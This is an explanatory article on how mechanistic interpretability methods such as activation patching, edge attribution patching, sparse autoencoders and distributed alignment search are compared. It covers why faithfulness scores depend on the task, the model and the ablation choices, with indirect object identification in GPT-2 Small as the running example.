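# Comparing Mechanistic Interpretability Methods: Why the Task and the Model Must Be Fixed, and How Benchmarks Fix Them

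## What is compared: methods, tasks, models and scores

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, but nobody writes down the procedure that those weights carry out. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares recovering this procedure to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers have proposed many methods for parts of this job. To find out which work best, they must choose a model, one of its behaviours and a score, then run the methods on that behaviour and compute the score for each.

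### Inside a transformer language model

The models here are transformer language models. Such a model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then adds to the vector at each position in turn. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

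The two kinds of component that add to the residual stream are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word can copy part of the residual stream from an earlier word. MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given text. OpenAI released GPT-2 Small in 2019, and mechanistic interpretability researchers have studied it more than any other model. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all.

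After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so, apart from a rescaling step near the end, each one raises or lowers particular logits by some amount.

### One task: indirect object identification

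In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must complete a sentence with the name of the indirect object. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and generated its sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

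Researchers usually measure the model's answer by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means the model ranks the right name above the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because other words can also follow "to".

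Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons to use the logit difference rather than the probability. First, a component that raises the logits of all names equally, without helping to choose between them, leaves the logit difference unchanged. Second, contributions to logits add up but contributions to probabilities don't, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference can rise either because the logit for "Mary" went up or because the logit for "John" went down, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

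A task also needs a counterfactual input, a changed version of the prompt whose activations the researcher substitutes for the original ones. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) change the second "John" to a third name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to". No name now appears twice, so nothing in the prompt makes Mary the likelier recipient, and the model gives "Mary" and "John" about the same probability.

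### Patching one attention head

Activation patching means replacing one internal activation with another to see how the output changes. The procedure for a single attention head, using the two prompts above, is as follows.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the output of the head.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one and let all later layers compute as usual.
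3. Compare the logit difference with that of an ordinary run on the original prompt.

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 16.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 14.6 | 14.5 | 0.1 |
| Original prompt, one head patched | 15.2 | 12.9 | 2.3 |

Patching the head lowers the logit difference by 1.2, about a third of the 3.4 that separates the two prompts. The head therefore carries some of the information that changing "John" to "Sally" removed. If patching a second head left the logit difference at 3.5, that would suggest only that the head does not contribute to the difference between these two prompts. A head that just signals that a name should come next behaves the same on both, so patching it has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces the difference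 between two prompts. If the researcher had replaced only "Mary" with "Alice", the experiment would have pointed to where the model holds the value of the names.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the original prompt into the counterfactual one, and see which activation restores the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can find different components. Suppose that a component C works only if both A and B give it the right input. Corrupting either A or B in the original run breaks the behaviour, so that experiment finds all three components. Restoring A alone in the counterfactual run doesn't help, because B is still wrong, so that experiment finds only C. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring finds all three and corrupting finds only C. This second case occurs in practice. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take over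 part of the IOI task when the usual heads stop working.

### Finding a circuit, finding a concept

One kind of method looks for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the task. Wang and colleagues' account of IOI is the standard example. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the last position, where it keeps the "name mover" heads from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues found the circuit largely by hand, tracing influence backwards from the logits. Later methods automate the search and usually rank connections, called edges, as well as components. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges by Hanna and colleagues' count, so patching them one by one is slow, and larger models have many more.

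The other kind of method starts with a concept that the network might use and looks for components that correspond to it (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). For the IOI prompt, a researcher might suppose that the model computes a variable, "the repeated name", with the value "John", and stores it in some part of the residual stream at a certain layer. To test this, the researcher runs the model on a second sentence in which Mary is the repeated name ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to") and copies only that part of the residual stream from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from "Mary" to "John".

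Models often spread one concept over many neurons (a neuron here means a single number in a hidden vector) and use one neuron for several concepts, so the part of a vector that holds a concept is often not a single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. Each of its two hidden neurons mixes both inputs, so exchanging one neuron between two runs can give an answer that the hypothesis does not predict. Rotating the pair of values by 20 degrees puts each input on its own axis, and exchanging one axis then gives the predicted answer every time. A featurizer is a function that re-expresses a hidden vector in new coordinates like these, and much of the work of finding a concept is finding a good featurizer.

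### Ablation and faithfulness

To check a circuit, researchers remove the contribution of every component outside it and test whether the model still shows the behaviour. This removal is called ablation. The network still needs a number where each contribution was, so researchers must choose a replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may rely on the usual average value of what they receive. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with the component's average over many texts. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name is in that position but removes which name it is. However, an average can be a value that the component never takes. Rai and colleagues relay the example of activations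 that lie on a circle, where the mean is the centre and none of the activations lie there. Counterfactual ablation avoids this problem by using the component's value on a counterfactual input, as in the patching example above, so each replacement is a value the component takes on a real text.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour under such a test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on the IOI prompts, and still reaches 3.1 when every edge outside the circuit is ablated. The circuit is then fairly faithful. Studies usually rescale the result so that 1 stands for the full model and 0 for a model with everything ablated, though the formula varies from paper to paper. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. A higher score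 is not always better, because some heads make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the model it is meant to explain. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in the IOI task.

The corresponding test for a concept repeats the exchange over many pairs of sentences and measures the share of pairs for which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues call this share interchange intervention accuracy.

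### Four methods

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge, for all edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the change in an edge's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the measure responds to a small change in that activation. This takes only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the response is linear, which may not be true, and on one task they found only a weak correlation with the exact patching effects (R² = 0.27).

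Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to fix one failure of that estimate. The gradient can be zero at the original prompt even when fully replacing the activation would change the answer. EAP-IG instead averages the gradients over several blends of the original and counterfactual inputs, five in their experiments.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a featurizer that needs no labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained a small second network to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a larger set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given text. Only after training do researchers work out what a feature stands for, by examining the texts on which it is active. One feature in the paper responded only to apostrophes.

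Distributed alignment search (DAS) needs a prior hypothesis about how a named variable affects the output. It uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the hidden vector so that exchanging a few of the rotated coordinates between runs changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats DAS as a form of activation patching in transformed coordinates.

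### How the original papers tested them

Each of these methods came with evidence that it worked. The evidence looks like this.

| Method and source | Tasks | Models | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP (Syed and colleagues) | IOI; Greater-Than (choosing an end year later than the start year); completing Python documentation | GPT-2 Small, and a smaller model for the Python task | Recovery of circuits that people had found earlier |
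| EAP-IG (Hanna and colleagues) | Six, including IOI and Greater-Than | GPT-2 Small | Faithfulness of the circuit |
| SAE (Cunningham and colleagues) | General text; IOI | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | How well a written description predicts a feature's activity; for IOI, how few features must change to shift the output |
| DAS (Geiger and colleagues) | Comparing pairs of symbols for equality; entailment between words | A small purpose-trained network; a fine-tuned language model | Interchange intervention accuracy |

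Six tasks is a lot for this literature, where studies have commonly used one or two tasks in one or two models. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) complain that most studies devise their own evaluations, which makes it difficult to measure progress or compare techniques. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the same reason for building a common benchmark, *MIB*.

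In the table, DAS reached 100% on both of its tasks, but that score cannot be compared with any in the SAE row. Only the two circuit methods were tested on the same tasks and model (IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small), and even their main measures differ. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with EAP-IG on both measures, the circuits from both methods overlapped heavily with those people had found earlier, but on many tasks the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful to the model.

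## The argument for fixing the task and the model

Even if researchers agreed on one measure for every circuit method, each score would still come from a particular task and model, and the method that scored best there might not score best elsewhere. The argument for comparing methods only on a fixed task and a fixed model has four premises.

1. A method's output explains one model's behaviour on one set of inputs.
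2. Researchers usually scale a method's score by the model's own behaviour, so equal scores in two models need not mean explanations of equal quality.
3. Two models may solve the same task by different mechanisms, and some models cannot solve it at all.
4. Researchers cannot run every method on every model and task.

The premises are enough to conclude that no single comparison establishes a general ranking of methods. The stronger conclusion, that no general ranking exists, also requires evidence that the order of methods changes from one task or model to another.

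### One model and one set of inputs

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found is a list of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. To learn which heads matter in a model with more layers, a researcher has to run the search again.

The set of inputs matters as much as the model. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input and the measure each largely define the task. In their example, if the counterfactual replaces a name in the IOI prompt with a random name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which differs from producing the indirect object. Two papers that report results "on IOI" may therefore have tested different behaviours. To define a task, a researcher has to specify the prompts, their counterfactual inputs and the measure of the answer. One such task in one model is a task-model pair.

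### Dividing by the model's own behaviour

To put faithfulness on a scale where 0 stands for the fully ablated model and 1 for the full model, Mueller and colleagues use this ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. (They subtract the two logits in the opposite order from the IOI example above, but the sign cancels in the ratio.)

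The ratio does not depend on the scale of the behaviour. If we multiply every value of m by one constant and add another, the added constant cancels in the subtractions and the multiplier cancels in the division, so f stays the same. In the invented example below, two models have the same f.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, m(N) | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Circuit, m(C) | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Everything ablated, m(∅) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
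| Faithfulness, f | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A logit difference of 4.0 means that Model A gives the right answer about 55 times the probability of the wrong one. With its circuit alone, the ratio is about 25. Model B's ratio is only 1.6, so its circuit reproduces most of a very weak preference. The score for Model B is also much less reliable, because a measurement error of 0.1 in m(C) would move f by 0.2, compared with 0.025 in Model A. If ablating everything leaves a model's logit difference unchanged, the denominator is zero and f is undefined.

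The choice of counterfactual changes f too. When researchers replace activations with those from a counterfactual prompt, ablating everything makes the model answer as it would on that prompt. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the circuit reaches 2.4. With the "Sally" prompt, on which the model has no preference between Mary and John, m(∅) is about 0, so f is about 0.6. With a prompt in which Mary is the giver, m(∅) might be −4.0, and if the circuit still reached 2.4, f would be 6.4/8.0, or 0.8.

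The best practical reason for fixing the task-model pair is that it avoids these problems. When two methods find circuits for the same pair, both scores use the same m(N) and m(∅), so the circuit with the higher m(C) also has the higher f, as long as the full model does better than the ablated one.

Fixing the task and the model doesn't settle which score is better. Mueller and colleagues point out in their survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that researchers use "faithfulness" in two conflicting senses. Some want a circuit to match the full model, including the components that make its answers worse, while others want only the components that produce good performance. A circuit with f = 0.95 is more faithful than one with f = 1.20 in the first sense, but less faithful in the second. The survey lists four more criteria for a circuit: whether it works on inputs outside the dataset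 used to find it, whether it includes every relevant component, whether it leaves out irrelevant ones, and whether a person can understand it. A method could do well on one criterion and badly on another.

### Different mechanisms, or no mechanism

Mueller and colleagues say in *MIB* that a model should generally be able to do a task well before a mechanistic analysis of it means much. They report that GPT-2 Small generates the right answer to 92% of IOI prompts, but to 10% or less on each of the benchmark's other tasks, which cover arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. A method could still return a circuit for addition in GPT-2 Small, but that circuit wouldn't be adding, because the model's accuracy on addition is zero.

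They also suggest that GPT-2 Small may rely on different mechanisms from larger models that have seen more data. If so, the scores and ranking of methods depend partly on the model, because each method suits some mechanisms better than others. For example, the extra gradient steps of EAP-IG gain little in a model where the response to patching is roughly linear, as EAP assumes, but could gain a lot in one where the gradient is often zero at the original prompt. The rotation that DAS learns is of no use if a single neuron already holds the variable, but very useful if the model spreads the variable over many neurons.

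### Methods that cannot run everywhere

Some methods have requirements that a given model or task may not meet. SAE-based methods need an SAE trained on the model being studied. DAS needs training data and a starting hypothesis, which can be wrong. The survey by Mueller and colleagues gives the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a fixed record of which squares held black or white pieces. Later work found that the network records pieces as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", labels that switch every turn. A supervised method that looked only for black and white could score poorly even though the network represented the board.

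Cost is another limit, since exact patching of every edge is already slow in GPT-2 Small.

These differences are one reason the survey recommends different methods for different goals. It suggests unsupervised methods such as SAEs for explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis, and a supervised search such as DAS for testing a specific hypothesis. A plain search over neurons, heads or whole layers may be enough if the goal is only to find where something happens in a model.

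A table of methods against task-model pairs will therefore have gaps. If a benchmark counts a gap as zero, it penalises a method for needing a hypothesis that nobody has. If it skips the gap, it averages the scores of different methods over different sets of pairs.

### Which premises support which conclusion

| Premise | No single comparison establishes a general ranking | No general ranking exists |
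|---|---|---|
| A method's output explains one model on one set of inputs | Supports it: one comparison covers one pair | No support: the same method could still win on every pair |
| Scores depend on the model's own behaviour | Supports it: scores from different pairs are not on a common scale | No support: the order within each pair is unaffected |
| Models may use different mechanisms, or none | Supports it: the order might change in another model | Supports it only if the order does change |
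| Some methods cannot run on some models or tasks | Supports it: some pairs are missing from the comparison | Partial support: there is no order on a pair where only one method runs |

The premises alone don't establish the bold conclusion, because they could all be true even if one method beat another on every pair of task and model where researchers can run both. A ranking would then exist, even though models could differ in their mechanisms and no single test would have proved the ranking.

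One confirmed reversal would rule out a ranking of methods that holds on every task-model pair. *MIB*'s results are one place to check whether real methods reverse in this way. Even if they do, a weaker general ranking by average performance would still be possible, but someone would have to decide how much each pair counts.

### How the weights can decide the winner

Take two invented methods, P and Q, and suppose that a higher score is better.

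| Task-model pair | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, small model | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| IOI, large model | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic, small model | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic, large model | 0.45 | 0.70 |

P wins on three of the four pairs. With equal weights, it also has the higher average. Other reasonable weights give a different answer.

| Weighting | Average of P | Average of Q | Winner |
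|---|---|---|---|
| All four pairs equal | 0.700 | 0.650 | P |
| Large model counts three times as much as the small one | 0.663 | 0.688 | Q |
| Arithmetic in the small model left out | 0.700 | 0.733 | Q |

Someone who wants to understand large models could defend the second weighting, and someone who found that the small model can't do arithmetic could defend the third. P's lead depends heavily on arithmetic in the small model. If the other three pairs share the remaining weight equally, P leads only when this pair counts for more than 10% of the total.

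Leaving a task-model pair out of a benchmark gives it a weight of zero, so choosing what to include also means choosing weights. Splitting a task into separate scores changes its weight too. Mueller and colleagues report accuracy separately for addition and subtraction, and for the easy and the hard science questions. A plain average over those columns would count arithmetic and science twice as much as IOI.

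The ranking can flip only because Q wins on at least one pair. If P had won on all four, it would have the higher average under any weights. Results for each pair are therefore more informative than the average, because they show whether the winner depends on the weights.

### Can many consistent results justify a general claim?

In their survey, Mueller and colleagues support both fixing the task-model pair and testing many pairs. They credit Huang and colleagues (2024), who built the RAVEL benchmark, with directly comparing different types of mediator "given the same model and task". A mediator is a unit that a method treats as a cause of the output, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in a hidden vector. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that researchers agree on a broad set of models, tasks and metrics to find out whether new methods bring real improvements.

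*MIB* follows this plan and draws fairly general conclusions. Mueller and colleagues find that the best methods for finding circuits are attribution methods, such as EAP, and methods that learn which components to keep. They take the results as evidence of real progress in the field, and they want users to consult their public leaderboard for the state of the art. They also accept that any set of models or tasks will be incomplete.

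These positions are compatible if results on many pairs can support a claim about untested pairs. This is ordinary induction, and it is a good reply to the view that a comparison supports no conclusion beyond its own pair. How far the results generalize depends on how many pairs were tested and where those pairs came from.

Suppose that method P beats method Q on all 12 pairs formed from four tasks and three models. If those pairs were a random, independent sample of the pairs that matter, Q could still be better on up to about 22% of them. At that rate, P would win all 12 about one time in twenty. But the 12 pairs are not independent, because they share tasks and models. If the three models behaved alike, there would be only four independent observations, and Q could be better on up to about 53% of pairs. Benchmark tasks are also not a random sample. Researchers pick many of them because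 earlier papers studied them or because the available models can do them.

The inference is stronger if the methods are tested on tasks that played no part in their development. Mueller and colleagues chose their multiple-choice and science questions for this reason, since repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that suit only those tasks. The inference is also stronger if researchers can explain why a method wins. For example, EAP-IG was designed to fix the problem of misleading zero gradients. If researchers find that these gradients are common in a new model, they have a better reason to expect EAP-IG to win there than if they only counted its past wins.

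Results from enough varied task-model pairs can strongly support a claim such as "P usually beats Q on tasks and models like these". A claim about a very different model needs some reason to think that model resembles the ones tested.

### Are 1.7% or 90% of neurons interpretable?

A dispute that began in October 2026 shows how widely results can differ when the model, the method and the criterion all change at once. In an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron here is a hidden unit in an MLP layer, and its poles are its positive and negative activations. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, "by our most generous measure".

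Cammarata uses the figure to argue that researchers can study neurons directly, without first training an SAE. The two percentages alone aren't enough to settle this. That would require scoring neurons and SAE features in the same model by the same criterion.

They are not a like-for-like comparison of neurons either, as the blogger thezvi pointed out. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons and is a larger version of GPT-2 Small, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The article also reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, which helps to separate the causes.

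| Figure | Model | What was counted | Method | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | OpenAI's automated project | That project's most generous measure |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | Modern AI tools | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | Preliminary audits with newer tools | One main job |

The first two rows cover the same model, so the rise of about 68 percentage points between them must come from the new tools and the new criterion. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is too small to explain the rise. The remaining 20 points might come from a real difference between the models, from counting poles instead of neurons, or from small differences in the criterion.

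The tools matter. Cammarata's essay describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. A tool also attributed some apparently unrelated functions to it, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Results also depend on the criterion for a single-meaning neuron. Cammarata says that his percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing, and he advises against reading it as a precise score. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct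 that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by what it adds to the output, because it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

Later work fixed one criterion and varied the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest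 model to 21.5% in the largest, which seems to support the view that larger models are cleaner. But the largest model has far more neurons in total, so it needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

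## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small: how the test changes the score

IOI in GPT-2 Small is the most studied task-model pair in the field, but papers disagree on how often the model gets the task right. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, Mueller and colleagues report 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. Naming the task and the model is therefore not enough to make scores comparable. The prompts differ, and part of the gap probably comes from the definition of success. Wang and colleagues count the model as correct whenever it ranks "Mary" above "John", even if its top prediction is "the".

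### The circuit and its score of 87%

Wang and colleagues sorted the heads in their circuit into classes. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the second "John" in two different ways, and S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information to the name movers.

To score the circuit, they mean-ablated every attention head outside it and left the MLP layers intact. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's value. Ablating any one MLP layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. The 87% is therefore a score for the circuit's attention heads together with every MLP layer.

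A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the two heads that work against the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. That made it slightly more faithful than the larger circuit that "Interpretability in the Wild" proposed. The paper preferred the larger circuit because of a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. Ablating the name movers in the full model lowered its logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The simpler circuit has no backup heads, so it can't match this. The larger circuit did well when random heads or whole classes of heads were removed. However, a search for the most damaging sets of heads found some that left a gap of 3.09 between the larger circuit and the full model, nearly the whole original logit difference. The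 simpler circuit did about as badly on that search.

### Changing the test, keeping the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much of a score like 87% comes from the circuit and how much from the test. They list six choices that a researcher makes when ablating parts of a model:

1. how finely to divide the model (layers, heads, neurons)
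2. whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths
3. what value to put in place of the original
4. which token positions to ablate
5. whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. They then varied the test of Wang and colleagues' circuit, including the choice of prompts and the averaging method.

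| Change to the test | Effect on the same circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another sentence (resampling) instead of the mean | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only when ablating heads |
| Treat all token positions alike, instead of using those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean over more sentences | Higher |
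| Put the names in the order "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of dividing two averages | Substantially higher |

Some versions of the test gave scores below 0% or above 100%. A score below 0% means the circuit ranks the wrong name first. The most worrying result came from ablating edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, which gave a median well over 100%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, so this version of the test is the closest to what they claimed.

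The last row of the table looks like a bookkeeping detail. An invented example with two prompts shows why it matters.

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.10 | 93% or 140% |

Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's gives 93%, while averaging the percentages for individual prompts gives 140%. Prompts on which the full model is nearly undecided can dominate the second figure. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, that prompt scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual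 prompts.

Circuits for other tasks can also score far from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Both circuits handle sentences that are ambiguous until a later word settles the meaning.

### The ablation is part of the question

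Miller and colleagues argue that these differences are often not measurement error, because different ablations define different circuits and no version of the test is the most accurate. Their best example uses Tracr, a tool that turns a written program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the algorithm is known exactly. The program computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". The only useful information that one connection in the model carries is each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in the connection's value from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zeros deletes the positions, so under that test the circuit has to include the connection.

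This affected a comparison of three discovery methods that Arthur Conmy and colleagues had run on this model. All three methods were based on resampling, but the researchers counted the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, and no method recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the right answer instead and adapted two of the methods to score connections directly, all three recovered it perfectly.

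In IOI, mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model picks the right name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model produce a name at all.

### Which heads a search finds

The year before, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had shown that such choices also affect which heads a researcher finds. They took 500 IOI prompts and corrupted the second "John" in two ways. Token replacement changes it to "Mary", which gives a normal sentence with the roles reversed. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the word's vector. They then restored one head at a time to its original value, and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The results below use the probability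 of the right name as the measure.

| Class of head in Wang and colleagues' circuit | Found with token replacement | Found with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each version found 6 of these 13 heads, but not the same 6. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise makes the model work abnormally, and they have some evidence. On ordinary sentences, the name movers give the indirect object 0.58 of their attention on average. After token replacement, their attention pattern is the same with the two names swapped, but after noise they divide their attention between both names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after token replacement, but only about half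 after noise.

The choice of measure also affects which heads are found. When the effect was measured by probability, token replacement missed one of the two negative name movers, heads that make the right answer less likely. After the replacement, the model gives the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no head can lower it by more than that. A negative head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as found, and this one lowered it by 0.022. Token replacement found both negative heads when the effect was measured by logit difference, which has no lower limit.

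The choice of word to corrupt also made a large difference. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every technique when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". They recommend token replacement and the logit difference, and advise trying several choices of word to corrupt. Two researchers who follow these sensible defaults could still corrupt different words and report different circuits.

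### Does the order of two circuits change?

A circuit's score can vary with the test without spoiling a comparison of methods. For example, if a new test raised every circuit's score by the same amount, the best circuit would still be the best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the ranking of circuits stays the same. It used four tasks in pretrained language models and ten from InterpBench, a set of small models whose circuits researchers know in advance. The four tasks are IOI, Greater-Than and acronym completion in GPT-2 Small, and completing Python documentation (Docstring) in a four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLP layers.

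They always compared two circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit would naturally reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Each circuit received two numbers:

- **F, faithfulness.** On 100 validation prompts, F is the average KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit, with a minus sign. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so F is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise. They computed F with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.
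- **Q, held-out behaviour.** On 100 other prompts, Q is the share on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. They always computed Q with resampling. (For Greater-Than, Q is the share on which the circuit gives a later year than the starting one.)

A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

The first experiment used circuits made by hand instead of circuits found by a discovery method. Each was a variant of the published circuit for its task, with some parts replaced by parts from outside the circuit. The changes ranged from a single replacement to 75% of the circuit. For IOI, this gave 180 variants of a circuit with 963 edges, and 16,110 pairs to compare. The table gives the share of pairs misranked.

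| Task | F with resampling | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks (range) | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

Someone who chose between two Greater-Than circuits by their zero-ablation score would pick the one with the higher Q slightly less than half the time. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit's Q was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than the other's. Among 30 variants with half the edges exchanged, 26 scored higher than the published circuit, although their average Q was about 56% and the published circuit's was 99.7%.

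Changing the measure doesn't remove the problem. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the logit difference and the probability difference. Their counts for IOI give these misranking rates.

| Measure used for F | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Logit difference | 2.9% | 8.3% | 78.7% |
| Probability difference | 9.8% | 7.8% | 74.4% |

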